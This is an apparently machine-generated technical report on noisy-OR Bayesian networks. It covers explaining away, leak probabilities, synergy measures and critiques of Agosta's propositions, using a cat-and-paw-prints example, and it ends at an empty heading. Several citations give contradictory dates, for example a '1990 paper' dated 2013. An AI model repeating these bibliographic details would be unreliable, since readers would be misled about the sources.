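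Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer's *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* gives a more intuitive explanation in terms of the mechanisms, for a model with hidden causes. If the output of an OR gate is off, then every input is off. A clean floor therefore means that the Persian left no prints (or isn't there), the tabby left no prints (or isn't there), and no stray left any. Each of these facts bears on only one cause. When there are prints, we learn only that at least one mechanism worked, which makes our beliefs about the causes depend on one another.

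Agosta calls the property conditional inter-causal independence, or CICI. It is "conditional" because it holds for only one state of the effect. As the previous section showed, the determinant can't be zero for both states unless one of the causes is irrelevant. *Inter-causal Independence and Heterogeneous Factorization* (2013) uses the similar term "intercausal independence" for a different property, that causes make independent contributions to an effect, whatever rule combines them. A gate that needs every mechanism to work has independent contributions in that sense, but its causes become dependent when the effect is absent and stay independent when it is present.

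If the causes were dependent to begin with, learning that the effect is absent leaves that dependence unchanged, as Agosta says in his discussion. The dependence can be measured by the odds ratio, which is the probability of both causes times the probability of neither, divided by the product of the probabilities of having each one alone. It equals 1 for independent causes. In the population where half of Persian owners keep a tabby, it is 0.10 × 0.72 / (0.10 × 0.08) = 9. A search that finds no prints changes all four probabilities, but the failure probabilities cancel, so the odds ratio is still 9. In this population, meeting the Persian after the search would raise the probability of a tabby from 0.024 to 0.17.

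Finding no prints is stronger evidence against the Persian than against the tabby, because the Persian leaves prints more reliably. The Persian was twice as probable as the tabby before the search and is only about 12 percent more probable after it. Agosta's remark that after finding no prints "we are no wiser about relative probabilities" of the animals in the household is right for the odds if the two cats are equally good at leaving prints, but these two are not.

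Hyttinen and colleagues use this property to measure causal strengths. To illustrate their abstract case, suppose that a drug can cause nausea, that both the drug and the nausea can cause headaches, and that an unrecorded infection can also cause both symptoms. An experimenter gives the drug to people at random and wants to know how strongly it causes headaches other than through nausea. Looking only at people without nausea excludes the indirect route, but selecting people by a symptom can make the drug and control groups differ in how many are infected. Among people with nausea, infection is less common in those who took the drug, because the drug may account for their nausea. But if nausea follows a noisy-OR, infection is equally common in both groups among people without nausea. Applying Cheng's formula for causal power to those people alone then gives the drug's direct strength.

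### A ceiling that does not hold

Agosta also tries to put a general limit on how probable a cause can remain when its effect is missing. His Proposition 8 concerns two causes with the same failure probability, k. With a prior of one half, he finds that the posterior is k / (1 + k), whatever the leak. This is correct because the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are k, which is equivalent to a probability of k / (1 + k).

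The proposition then adds that k is an upper bound on the posterior for every prior. This is wrong. With prior b, the posterior is

P(cause | effect absent) = b × k / (1 − b + b × k)

This is less than k only if b < 1 − b + b × k, which rearranges to b < 1 / (2 − k). Above that prior, the posterior exceeds the supposed ceiling of k. For a failure probability of 0.2, the limit is 1 / 1.8, or about 0.556. A tabby with a prior of 0.6 ends up at 0.23, and one with a prior of 0.9 ends up at 0.64, more than three times the supposed ceiling of 0.2. The values in the right-hand column of the table above exceed this ceiling in every row except the last.

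No upper bound below 1 on the posterior can hold for all priors, because large enough prior odds stay large when multiplied by a fixed number. Someone who is 99 percent sure that there is a tabby, perhaps because the owner mentioned it, should still be 95 percent sure after searching the house and finding nothing. Agosta notes elsewhere in the same paper that the posterior approaches 1 as the prior does, which is hard to reconcile with a bound of k. For any prior up to one half, the posterior is at most k / (1 + k).

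### The objection from practice

Some researchers consider it a fault that the causes are independent once the effect is known to be missing. Fenton, Noguchi and Neil proposed two repairs in 2019, one in *An Extension to the Noisy-OR Function to Resolve the 'Explaining Away' Deficiency* and the other in a companion paper, *Addressing the Practical Limitations of Noisy-OR*. Cruz and colleagues, who include Fenton, confirm that "precisely" this independence motivated both papers.

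A blog post summarising the two papers, *New research published in IEEE Transactions makes building accurate Bayesian networks easier* (2019), illustrates the problem with a terrorist organisation made up of several independent cells. In any week, an attack is unlikely if no cell shows heightened activity. Each active cell brings some chance of an attack, and the chance grows with the number of active cells. According to the post, the noisy-OR approximates many relationships like this one but fails to capture the real-world implications when there is no attack.

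The post gives no probabilities, so suppose each of two cells is active in a fifth of all weeks and has a strength of 0.5. After a week without an attack, the probability that a given cell was active falls from 0.2 to 0.11. If an analyst then learns that the first cell was active all week, the second cell's probability stays at 0.11 under the noisy-OR. The critics instead want a negative dependence, which the companion paper's full title calls "anti-correlation", so that discovering one active cell lowers belief that others were active. This has some intuitive appeal because if two active cells would almost certainly have produced an attack, a quiet week with one cell active makes it doubtful that the other was active too.

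Fenton and colleagues' repair changes only one column of the noisy-OR table, the one in which all the causes are present. According to the post, this resolves "most (but not all)" of the deficiencies. The companion paper offers what the post calls a complete solution. It replaces the yes-or-no variables with ranked nodes, whose states form an ordered scale, and combines them with a weighted average. This needs software that supports it, such as the commercial program AgenaRisk, whereas anyone can change a column by hand.

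In the cat example, which has two causes, the last column is a single free number, the probability of prints in a house with both cats. The noisy-OR sets it to 0.981. Raising it to 0.995 lowers the probability of *no* prints from 0.019 to 0.005. If the visitor has met the Persian, finding no prints now multiplies the odds of the tabby by 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.053. If the visitor knows there is no Persian, the factor is still 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. The change also moves the determinant of the absent half of the table from zero to about −0.013. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), a paper from 1990, proves that the sign of this determinant determines the direction of the dependence between two causes that were independent beforehand. A negative sign means that learning of one cause lowers belief in the other.

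The repair has less effect when there are more than two causes, because changing the last column breaks only the previous section's equation for the full set of causes. With three cells, the equations for pairs still hold, so if the analyst knows that the third cell was quiet, the other two remain exactly as independent as before. The post also mentions an organisation with twenty cells, which would need a table with 1,048,576 columns. If each cell is active half the time, all twenty are active together about once in a million weeks, so changing the last column would make almost no difference to what the analyst concludes from finding one cell active.

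### When do mechanisms fail independently?

The natural reply to the objection is that the noisy-OR gives the right answer whenever its assumptions are true. Suppose each cell plans its own attack and each plan fails for its own reasons. A quiet week then means that every active cell failed. An analyst who learns that the first cell was active can infer that its plan failed, but this is no evidence about whether the second cell had a plan. The critics themselves describe the cells as independent, which fits this reading quite well.

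The objection is reasonable if the cells work together when both are active, for example by pooling explosives, so that they are less likely to fail together than their separate records suggest. But a shared obstacle can also make them more likely to fail together. If a border closure stops every plan, a quiet week is weak evidence of how many cells were active, and learning that one was active without result makes a closure more likely. It would be a mistake to assume the negative dependence that the critics want in this case. The muddy garden from the first section is similar, because the Persian fails to leave prints only when the tabby does too.

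| Probability of prints with both cats | How the mechanisms fail | Factor for the tabby, Persian present | Tabby after no prints, Persian present | Tabby after no prints, Persian unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.905 | Together, as in the muddy garden | 1 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| 0.981 | Independently | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.995 | Together less often than by chance | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

In the muddy garden, once the visitor has met the Persian, the missing prints don't lower belief in the tabby at all. If the visitor knows nothing about the Persian, the choice hardly matters, as the last column of the table shows. With a prior of only 0.2 for the Persian, houses with both cats are too rare to affect the average much. The dispute is therefore about what to believe when the effect is missing and another of its causes is known to be present.

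It also concerns how the causes act, not how often they occur together. Cruz and colleagues describe causes that enhance each other as positively correlated, and predict that when the effect is absent, learning of one such cause should lower belief in the other. This is right for causes that enhance each other's *action*, as in the bottom row of the table, but backwards for causes that merely tend to occur together. In the example of Persian owners with a taste for tabbies, meeting the Persian raised the probability of the tabby from 0.024 to 0.17. Cruz and colleagues separate the two ideas later in the paper, using an example about cooks. The smell of one cook's soup may draw other cooks into the kitchen to make more, which affects how many are cooking. Or cooks who happen to be there together may collaborate, which affects how the soup turns out.

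Defenders of the noisy-OR don't claim that real mechanisms always fail independently, and how often they do is an empirical question. *Counterfactual diagnosis* argues that the model suits diseases because a disease is typically, by definition, enough to cause its symptoms by itself. It concedes that interactions between causes will probably keep relative risks from always multiplying, but treats the rule as a good approximation. Hyttinen and colleagues tested a related question by simulating data from a version of the model in which causes could interact. They varied the amount of interaction and of hidden common causes, then checked how well the fitted models predicted the results of experiments that set two variables at once. The noisy-OR was accurate only when there was little interaction, while an ordinary Bayesian network without hidden variables could handle interaction but was accurate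 only when hidden common causes were weak.

The assumption is hard to check against records because the disputed entry describes a rare event within a rare group. Among 300 houses with both cats, we would expect about six without prints under the noisy-OR and one or two under the altered table. Only 2 percent of houses in the example have both cats, so finding 300 of them would mean visiting about 15,000 houses.

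## How far can an observed effect raise belief in a cause?

B is the cause in question, p_B is its strength, and Q is still the probability that the effect would be absent if B were absent. Q cancels out of the likelihood ratio when the effect is absent, but not when it is present. The value of an observed effect as evidence for B therefore depends on everything else that could have produced the effect.

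P(effect | B absent) = 1 − Q

P(effect | B present) = 1 − (1 − p_B) × Q = 1 − Q + p_B × Q

Dividing the second line by the first gives

likelihood ratio of an observed effect = 1 + p_B × Q / (1 − Q)

*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, a 1993 paper (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013), derives the same two probabilities for diseases and medical findings, with α in place of Q.

Neither p_B nor Q / (1 − Q) can be negative, so the ratio is never below 1 and seeing the effect never lowers the odds of B. The ratio rises with Q, because an effect that would rarely happen without B is better evidence for B. As with a missing effect, this assumes that B is independent of the other causes or that we know which of them are present. If tabby owners never kept a Persian, and a tabby left prints only one time in ten, prints would be evidence for a Persian and would multiply the tabby's odds by 0.60.

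### How other causes weaken the evidence

Suppose the other causes are independent of one another and nobody has checked for them. Each one produces the effect only if it is present and its mechanism works, which has a probability of prior × strength. Therefore

Q = (1 − λ) × product over the other causes of (1 − prior × strength)

For a visitor who finds prints and knows nothing about the Persian, Q for the tabby is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.779. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.8 × 0.779 / 0.221, or about 3.8, which raises the tabby's probability from 0.1 to about 0.30. The same prints raise the Persian's probability from 0.2 to 0.64. The Persian's probability rises more because the Persian leaves prints more reliably and the tabby is rarer.

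Prints are weak evidence for a tabby because 22 percent of houses without one have prints anyway. A common or strong alternative cause raises that figure. Only the product of its prior and its strength matters, so a Persian that lived in 90 percent of houses and left prints 20 percent of the time would weaken the evidence by the same amount.

Many rare alternative causes can also together weaken the evidence for any one cause. The medical network QMR-DT has 4,000 findings and, by Heckerman and Shwe's count, 40,000 links between diseases and findings, so on average ten diseases can cause a given finding. If a finding has a leak of 0.01 and only one disease can cause it, with strength 0.8, observing the finding gives a likelihood ratio of 80 for that disease. Adding nine other diseases, each with a prior of 0.01 and a strength of 0.5, lowers the ratio to 15.

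Unobserved causes therefore act like a larger leak, so a modeller who leaves out a cause has to increase the leak to account for it. In the cat example, dropping the Persian means raising the leak from 0.05 to 0.221, which keeps the tabby's likelihood ratio at 3.8. Leaving the leak at 0.05 would give the tabby a ratio of 16.2 and a probability of 0.64. Provan describes a program, Netview, that makes this kind of correction automatically when someone saves only part of the CPCS network. In that network, an enlarged liver has four diseases as predecessors, and Netview changes its leak when the saved part contains fewer than four of them.

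### The ceiling set by the leak

Ruling out other causes raises Q, but never above 1 − λ, because nobody can rule out the leak. The most that one observed effect can do is therefore

highest likelihood ratio = 1 + p_B × (1 − λ) / λ

Henrion's version of the strength includes the leak, and dividing it by the leak gives this value. For the tabby, the value is 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2.

| Leak | Ceiling at strength 0.8 | Ceiling at strength 1 | Highest posterior from a prior of 0.1, at strength 0.8 |
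|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 80.2 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 800.2 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

Halving the leak from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly doubles the ceiling, while raising the strength from 0.8 to 1 increases it by at most 25%. When the leak is much smaller than the strength, the ceiling is roughly p_B / λ, so it keeps rising as the leak approaches zero, whereas the strength cannot exceed 1.

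The ceiling is at most 1/λ, however strong the cause is. This limit holds in any model where causes only raise the chance of an effect, not just in the noisy-OR. The effect then has a probability of at least λ without B and at most 1 with it, so the ratio can't exceed 1/λ. An effect can raise a cause's probability above one half only if the cause's prior odds are greater than the leak. A symptom with a leak of 0.05 can't raise the probability of a disease that affects one person in a thousand above 2 percent.

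Under the noisy-OR, the observed effect provides the strongest evidence for B when every other cause is absent. That isn't true of causes that work jointly, such as the lit cigarette and the dry forest, because a fire is better evidence of a cigarette if the forest was dry.

If the leak is zero and every other cause is excluded, Q is 1 and there is no ceiling. The effect then proves B, even if B was improbable and rarely produces the effect, as long as its prior and strength are both above zero. A tabby that left prints in only one house in a thousand would still be the only possible explanation. This proof requires a complete list of causes, because a leak of zero means that no unlisted cause exists. If the visitor hasn't ruled out the Persian, a zero leak only raises the tabby's ratio from 3.8 to 4.6.

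### Why the two directions differ

How strongly a missing effect counts against a cause depends only on the cause's strength, but how strongly an observed effect supports it depends mostly on how often the effect happens without the cause. Raising the tabby's strength from 0.8 to 0.99 makes missing prints twenty times stronger as evidence against it, but only raises the ceiling for observed prints from 16.2 to 19.8. With the strength kept at 0.8, cutting the leak from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the ceiling for observed prints to 160 and doesn't change the evidence from missing prints.

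The contrast between observing an effect and not observing it is greatest when the cause is weak and the effect almost never occurs otherwise. With a strength of 0.1 and a leak of 0.001, observing the effect can multiply the odds of the cause by about 100, while not observing it multiplies them by only 0.9.

School tests are closer to the opposite case. In *Modelling Assessment Rubrics through Bayesian Networks* (2022), the causes are a student's skills, the effect is a right answer, and the leak is the chance of guessing the answer without any relevant skill. Suppose a question has four options, so the leak is 0.25, and the skill has a strength of 0.8. A right answer multiplies the odds that the student has the skill by at most 3.4, and a wrong answer divides them by 5. Starting from 0.5, the probability of the skill rises to at most 0.77 or falls to 0.17. With ten options instead of four,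 the maximum multiplier would rise to 8.2, but a wrong answer would still divide the odds by 5.

### Agosta's approximation

Agosta expresses the ceiling as a posterior probability. Proposition 10 concerns two causes with the same failure probability, k. Once we have seen the effect and know that the other cause is absent, it gives a lower bound on belief in B, whose prior is b:

P(B | effect, other cause absent) > 1 − (1 − b) × λ / (b × (1 − k × (1 − λ)))

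Agosta adds that the probability of B given the effect is roughly 1 − λ when k is small and b is near one half. With a leak λ of 0.05, observing the effect would make B about 95 percent probable.

The formula subtracts one divided by the posterior odds. The bound is therefore always true, but it is close only when those odds are large, and useless when they are 1 or less. The equal failure probabilities don't matter here, because a cause known to be absent has no chance to fail. We can therefore try the formula on the tabby, with k = 0.2, a leak of 0.05 and several priors.

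| Prior | Exact posterior | Agosta's bound | Approximation, 1 − λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | below zero | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.95 |

Agosta describes the approximation's error as second order in k and the leak λ, meaning that it involves only products such as λ² or k × λ. This is right when the prior is one half. For any other prior, the error is proportional to λ, and for a rare cause it is very large. Most diseases and faults are rare, so 1 − λ is a poor guide to diagnosis, and the exact posterior takes no more work to calculate.

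### How much an error in the leak matters

In the master's thesis *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian networks of the noisy-OR model and its generalisations*, Kaemingk (2021) examines how much an error in a cause's strength changes the cause's posterior probability. When the effect is observed and the strength is between 0.6 and 1, the posterior changes at most 0.417 times as fast as the strength, so an error of 0.1 in the strength shifts the posterior by at most about 0.04. When the effect is absent, the posterior can change much faster.

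Kaemingk repeatedly found the figure 0.417 across versions of the model but did not explain it. It follows from the likelihood ratio. At strength x, the logarithm of the posterior odds changes at most 1/x times as fast as the strength. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the logarithm of its odds, so the posterior probability changes at most 1 / (4x) times as fast as the strength. At x = 0.6, the lowest strength in Kaemingk's range, this limit is 1 / 2.4 ≈ 0.417.

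The same argument gives a limit of 1 / (4λ) for errors in the leak. The limit is 5 for a leak of 0.05 and 25 for a leak of 0.01, so small absolute errors in the leak can have a large effect. Kaemingk's conclusion that the leak has little influence is about how a leak affects errors in the *strengths*. The thesis includes no test of errors in the leak itself.

How close the posterior comes to this limit depends on what else could explain the effect, so a poorly estimated leak can go unnoticed until someone rules out the main alternatives. Suppose the leak in the cat example is set at 0.05 but the true value is 0.025. If the visitor knows that there is no Persian, the tabby's probability after finding prints comes out as 0.64 when it should be 0.78. If the visitor doesn't know whether there is a Persian, it comes out as 0.30 when it should be 0.32.

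Laskey (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, gives a general method for calculating such slopes for any number in a network, including the strengths and leak of a noisy-OR. An expert can use them to find the influential numbers, then work out plausible ranges for those alone. (The noisy-OR expressions as printed are slopes of the probabilities, whereas the general formula needs slopes of their logarithms, so each still has to be divided by the matching probability.)

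In Laskey's example, a breathless patient has been to Asia and may have tuberculosis. The posterior probability of tuberculosis is 18 times more sensitive to the probability of tuberculosis among travellers to Asia than to any entry in the conditional probability table for breathlessness. Bronchitis is common in this network and nobody has ruled it out, so the result resembles the case of the unknown Persian.

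### Choosing a leak in practice

The plant pathologist who helped Henrion build the apple tree network first described each probability with a phrase such as "unlikely", then chose a number, usually from a list of thirteen that began 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1. The steps in this list are small enough for strengths but too large for leaks. If a cause has strength 0.8, observing the effect can multiply the odds of the cause by at most about 80 when the leak is 0.01 and about 16 when it is 0.05, while a leak of 0 sets no limit. Henrion warns that assigning 0 can have a drastically different effect from assigning 0.01, and argues that it is more reasonable to treat people's vagueness about probabilities as uniform on a log-odds scale. For a leak, this means asking whether the effect occurs by itself one time in a hundred or one time in a thousand, instead of asking for a figure to the nearest percentage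 point.

People who are unsure of the leak should use its average, not its most likely value. Suppose a visitor is 90 percent sure that only these two kinds of cat could leave prints in the neighbourhood, and would put the leak at 0.1 if that were wrong. The most likely leak is zero, and with that value prints would prove that there is a tabby once the Persian is ruled out. The average is 0.01, which gives a ceiling of 80. The average is right for a single observation because the probability of the effect rises linearly with the leak. Díez makes the same point about uncertain parameters in general, which is that calculations in a network can use their means and ignore their spread.

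It also helps to check how a source defines "leak". *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020), which describes a medical noisy-OR network, uses "leak probability" for a number that multiplies the chance that a symptom is *absent*. That number is 1 − λ in this report's notation. Mistaking it for λ would mean entering 0.95 instead of 0.05, which would cut the tabby's ceiling from 16.2 to 1.04.

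The same paper suggests getting a network's probabilities from several independent medical experts or from health records. To estimate a leak, we need records of people with none of the listed causes, and we need many of them if the leak is small. If 300 houses without either cat show no prints, the leak could still be as high as 0.01 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With that evidence, we could justify multiplying the tabby's odds by 80 when we find prints, but not treating the prints as proof.

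## Can learning of a rival cause push belief below its starting point?

A visitor who finds paw prints, and knows nothing else about the house, should raise the probability of a tabby from 0.1 to about 0.30. If a Persian then walks in, the probability drops to 0.107, because a Persian would probably have left prints anyway, which makes the prints weak evidence for a tabby. If the visitor instead learns that there is no Persian, the probability rises to 0.64. The usual name for the fall is explaining away, and Cruz and colleagues call the rise augmentation.

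Both figures come from the likelihood ratio of an observed effect. In a house with a Persian, a tabby raises the probability of prints only from 0.905 to 0.981, a ratio of 1.084. Without a Persian, the ratio is 16.2, its maximum.

Explaining away and augmentation always occur together. After finding the prints, the visitor gives the Persian a probability of 0.64. The tabby's probability of 0.30 is a weighted average of its value if there is a Persian (0.107) and its value if there isn't (0.643): 0.64 × 0.107 + 0.36 × 0.643. Because it is an average, if learning that there is a Persian would lower it, learning that there isn't one must raise it.

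The size of the fall depends on how strong the rival is. In the table, only the Persian's strength changes.

| Persian's strength | Tabby after prints | Tabby after prints, Persian present | Tabby after prints, Persian absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.101 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.100 | 0.64 |

The tabby's probability returns to its prior only if the Persian never fails to leave prints. With the Persian present, Q is (1 − λ) × q_A, where q_A is the Persian's failure probability. The likelihood ratio, 1 + p_B × Q / (1 − Q), equals 1 only when Q is zero. Several weaker rivals together can nearly produce this result. For example, two rivals of strength 0.9, both present, affect the tabby's probability as much as one of strength 0.99.

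### Why belief stops at the prior

The tabby's probability never drops below 0.1 in the table. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability, so we can suppose the visitor meets the Persian first. Owning one kind of cat has no bearing on owning the other, so the tabby's probability stays at 0.1. The visitor then finds prints. A tabby can only make prints more likely, so finding them raises its probability to 0.107. In the original order, meeting the Persian can therefore undo at most the support that the prints provided.

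Agosta states this floor as Proposition 7. Write b for the tabby's prior, r for the probability of prints with both cats and t for their probability with only the Persian. The tabby's probability, given prints and a Persian, is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × t)

This is greater than b whenever r is greater than t. According to the proposition, the result is strictly above the prior. That is true unless the rival has strength 1, in which case r and t are both 1 and the result equals the prior.

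The proof of the floor needs only two conditions: the causes were independent beforehand, and adding B to A never makes the effect less likely. It doesn't use the noisy-OR formula, although Agosta presents the floor as a property of the noisy-OR. The floor therefore holds even when the mechanisms don't fail independently. In the muddy garden, where a house with both cats shows prints no more often than a house with only the Persian, learning of the Persian returns the tabby's probability to exactly 0.1. If the probability of prints with both cats is 0.995 instead of 0.981, the tabby's probability falls to 0.109.

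Belief can fall below the prior if the causes interfere with each other. Suppose the Persian chased the tabby over the prints, so that the probability of finding prints in a house with both cats was 0.85. Finding prints and a Persian would then lower the probability of a tabby to 0.094. Agosta's extreme case is "complete exclusion", where the effect occurs when exactly one of the two causes is present. Observing the effect and one cause then proves that the other is absent.

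The starting point can reflect other evidence as well as the frequency of tabbies in the population. If a neighbour's remark had already raised the tabby's probability to 0.6, finding prints and then meeting the Persian would leave it at 0.62. Agosta concludes that this kind of competition between causes can't defeat other support for a hypothesis. That holds as long as the other support doesn't depend on whether there is a Persian.

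Proposition 9 estimates how far above the prior belief stops when both causes have the same failure probability, k. As printed, it describes the case where both the effect and the rival are absent, but the formula belongs to the case where both are present. It also gives the following expression as a lower bound:

b × (1 + k × (1 − λ) × (1 − b))

The expression always overestimates the exact value, but it is a good approximation when k is small. With a prior of 0.1 and a leak of 0.05, it gives 0.1171 for k = 0.2, where the exact value is 0.1166. For k = 0.9, it gives 0.177, where the exact value is 0.150.

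### Rivals that were related beforehand

If the causes are not independent, meeting the Persian changes belief in the tabby even before anyone looks for prints. The floor is then the probability of a tabby *given a Persian*, which can be far below the tabby's prior.

Suppose the two breeds fight, so only 1 percent of Persian owners keep a tabby, although 10 percent of all households do. Finding prints raises the tabby's probability from 0.1 to 0.28. Meeting the Persian then lowers it to 0.011, about a ninth of its starting value. The probability falls below 0.1 because the two breeds rarely share a home. Without any prints, meeting the Persian would have lowered it to 0.010, so the prints still count slightly in the tabby's favour.

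Mutually exclusive causes are the limiting case. If no household keeps both a Persian and a tabby, meeting the Persian lowers belief in a tabby to zero, even in a house with clean floors.

People often treat competing explanations as mutually exclusive even when more than one could be true. In the original example, a visitor who made this mistake would conclude on meeting the Persian that there was no tabby, although about one in nine such houses have a tabby.

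### Why two causes of an observed effect compete

The floor applies to any independent causes that only raise the chance of their effect. But it doesn't guarantee that learning of one cause lowers belief in the other. For that, we need the determinant of the half of the table where the effect is present:

P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) − P(effect | A alone) × P(effect | B alone)

In the cat example this is 0.981 × 0.05 − 0.905 × 0.81 = −0.684. Substituting the noisy-OR formula into all four terms and multiplying out, most of the products cancel, leaving

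determinant for an observed effect = −(1 − λ) × p_A × p_B

For the cats, that is −0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, which is −0.684 again. The result is negative whenever both causes have some strength and the leak is below 1. So once someone observes the effect in a noisy-OR with two independent causes, learning that one cause is present always makes the other less likely.

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) give an example with two linked noisy-ORs in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, the 1990 paper that proved the rule about the determinant's sign. Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. The cause could be a cold, which has a prior of 0.08, or an allergy to a cat. He then notices small paw prints, which a cat or a dog could have left, and later hears a dog bark.

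With the paper's probabilities, sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52. The paw prints make a cat more likely, which lowers the probability of a cold to 0.27. The bark offers another explanation for the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and the probability of a cold rises to about 0.45, which the paper's program prints as 0.44. If Harry saw a cat, the probability of a cold would fall to 0.105, still above its prior.

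Henrion and Druzdzel also describe causes that do the opposite. Flammable material and an ignition source can together start a fire, which produces smoke. Suppose smoke has probability 0.5 when both are present and 0.01 otherwise, and the prior is 0.2 for flammable material and 0.1 for an ignition source. Seeing smoke raises the probability of an ignition source from 0.1 to 0.55. Finding flammable material raises it further, to 0.85, while learning that there was none returns it to 0.1. So although the determinant is positive, the probability of an ignition source still doesn't fall below its prior.

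This reversal needs causes that are weak on their own. For independent causes, it happens only if

P(effect | both) > P(effect | A alone) × P(effect | B alone) / P(effect | neither)

For the cats, the right-hand side is 0.905 × 0.81 / 0.05, or 14.7. No probability can be that large, so the Persian and the tabby would compete whatever the probability of prints with both cats. The same holds for any two independent causes if the product of their single-cause probabilities is greater than the leak. A modeller who is unsure whether the noisy-OR is exactly right can therefore often still be sure that explaining away will occur.

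The determinant gives the direction of the dependence but not its size. Agosta points out that multiplying every probability in the table by the same number changes the determinant without changing any posterior. Halving all four probabilities of prints would change the determinant from −0.684 to −0.171, but learning of the Persian would lower the probability of the tabby by as much as before.

A ratio of the same terms avoids this problem. In the cat example, it is 0.981 × 0.05 / (0.905 × 0.81), or about 0.067. The odds ratio between the two causes after the evidence is their odds ratio before it multiplied by this number. Independent causes have an odds ratio of 1, so finding prints lowers it to about 0.067, a strong negative dependence.

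The same calculation works for causes that were related beforehand. If half of Persian owners keep a tabby, compared with a tenth of other households, the odds ratio is 9 before the prints are seen and 0.60 afterwards. Learning of the Persian still lowers the probability of a tabby, but only from 0.56 to 0.52. If 70 percent of Persian owners keep a tabby, the odds ratio goes from 21 to 1.4, and learning of the Persian instead raises the probability of a tabby from 0.69 to 0.72.

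### Additive and product synergy

Product synergy is the sign of the determinant at one state of the effect, so each table with a yes-or-no effect has two product synergies.

Additive synergy instead compares how much one cause raises the probability of the effect with and without the other:

P(effect | both) + P(effect | neither) − P(effect | A alone) − P(effect | B alone)

A Persian raises the probability of prints by 0.855 in a house without a tabby but by only 0.171 in a house with one. The difference, called the additive synergy, is −0.684, which equals the determinant. By Agosta's Proposition 4, additive synergy is the determinant for an observed effect minus the determinant for an absent one. (The wording calls this a sum, but the formula and the proof subtract.) The second determinant is zero in a noisy-OR, so the two measures are equal, which is Proposition 5. Proposition 6 is that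 both are negative, and Agosta refers to his thesis for a missing step in the proof. The formula −(1 − λ) × p_A × p_B supplies that step.

*Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 2013) illustrates the two ideas with HIV infection. Condom use and sexual intercourse have negative additive synergy, because using a condom reduces how much intercourse adds to the risk. Needle sharing and intercourse have negative product synergy. If someone is infected, learning that they shared needles makes it less likely that intercourse was the cause.

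Outside the noisy-OR, the two measures can have opposite signs, so positive additive synergy does not rule out explaining away. Suppose an effect has probability 0.1 with neither cause, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.8 with both. Each cause adds 0.3 by itself and 0.4 when the other is present, so additive synergy is positive. But the determinant is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.08, so after someone observes the effect, learning that one cause is present still lowers the probability of the other.

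The reverse inference is safer. Henrion and Druzdzel say that positive product synergy implies positive additive synergy if "either or both" causes make the effect more likely, but both must do so. Suppose the effect has probability 0.5 with neither cause, 0.9 with a promoting cause alone, 0.1 with a preventive cause alone and 0.2 with both. The determinant is (0.2 × 0.5) − (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.01, but additive synergy is (0.2 + 0.5) − (0.9 + 0.1) = −0.3.

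Product synergy also has a practical use in diagnosis. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, argue that competition between causes justifies Occam's razor, the preference for explanations with no unnecessary assumptions, and helps a program prune its search for likely diagnoses. In the cat example, finding prints gives the Persian a probability of 0.64 and the tabby 0.30. Multiplying these as if they were independent would give a probability of 0.19 for both cats together. The correct figure is 0.07, because one cat is usually enough to explain the prints.

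### Causes that nobody has observed

The competition between two causes can depend on a third cause, even when nobody knows whether the third is present. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013) show this in their 1993 paper, *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, with a table for causes A, B and X. Each cause can only raise the probability of the effect, and A and B play identical roles.

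| P(effect) | X present | X absent | X unknown, with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Only one of A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither A nor B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Determinant | −0.046 | −0.040 | +0.047 |

If we know whether X is present, learning that either A or B is present makes the other less likely. But if we don't know, it makes the other more likely, as long as the probability of X is between about 0.13 and 0.85.

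Druzdzel and Henrion explain that the determinant is a quadratic function of the probability of X, so it can be negative at both ends of the range and positive in between. Suppose B has a prior of 0.1 and someone observes the effect. X then has a probability of 0.97 if A is absent, because little else could have produced the effect, but only 0.75 if A is present. X is also a rival of B, so making X less likely makes B more likely. This indirect gain outweighs the direct competition between A and B, so B has a probability of 0.18 when A is present and 0.16 when it is absent.

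A noisy-OR never reverses in this way. If X is independent of A and B, not knowing about it has the same effect as a larger leak, and the table for A and B is still a noisy-OR. Writing x for the probability of X and p_X for its strength, the determinant becomes

−(1 − λ) × (1 − x × p_X) × p_A × p_B

An unobserved cause can bring this closer to zero but can't make it positive. The same is true of any number of unobserved causes, even if they depend on one another, as long as they are independent of A and B.

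Druzdzel and Henrion give a longer proof of the result. They define a new version of product synergy, using a matrix with an entry for each pair of states of X. The weighted sum of the entries must keep the same sign for every distribution of X, and they show that the noisy-OR meets this requirement. They call p, q and r "inhibitor probabilities", which would normally mean failure probabilities, but the formulas use them as strengths. Anyone who entered failure probabilities would get the wrong size for the determinant.

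In models outside the noisy-OR, checking interactions one case at a time can mislead, as the example shows. An expert could correctly say that A and B compete whatever the state of X, but a program that relied on this would still move belief in the wrong direction when X was unknown.

### Does a rival explanation refute a hypothesis?

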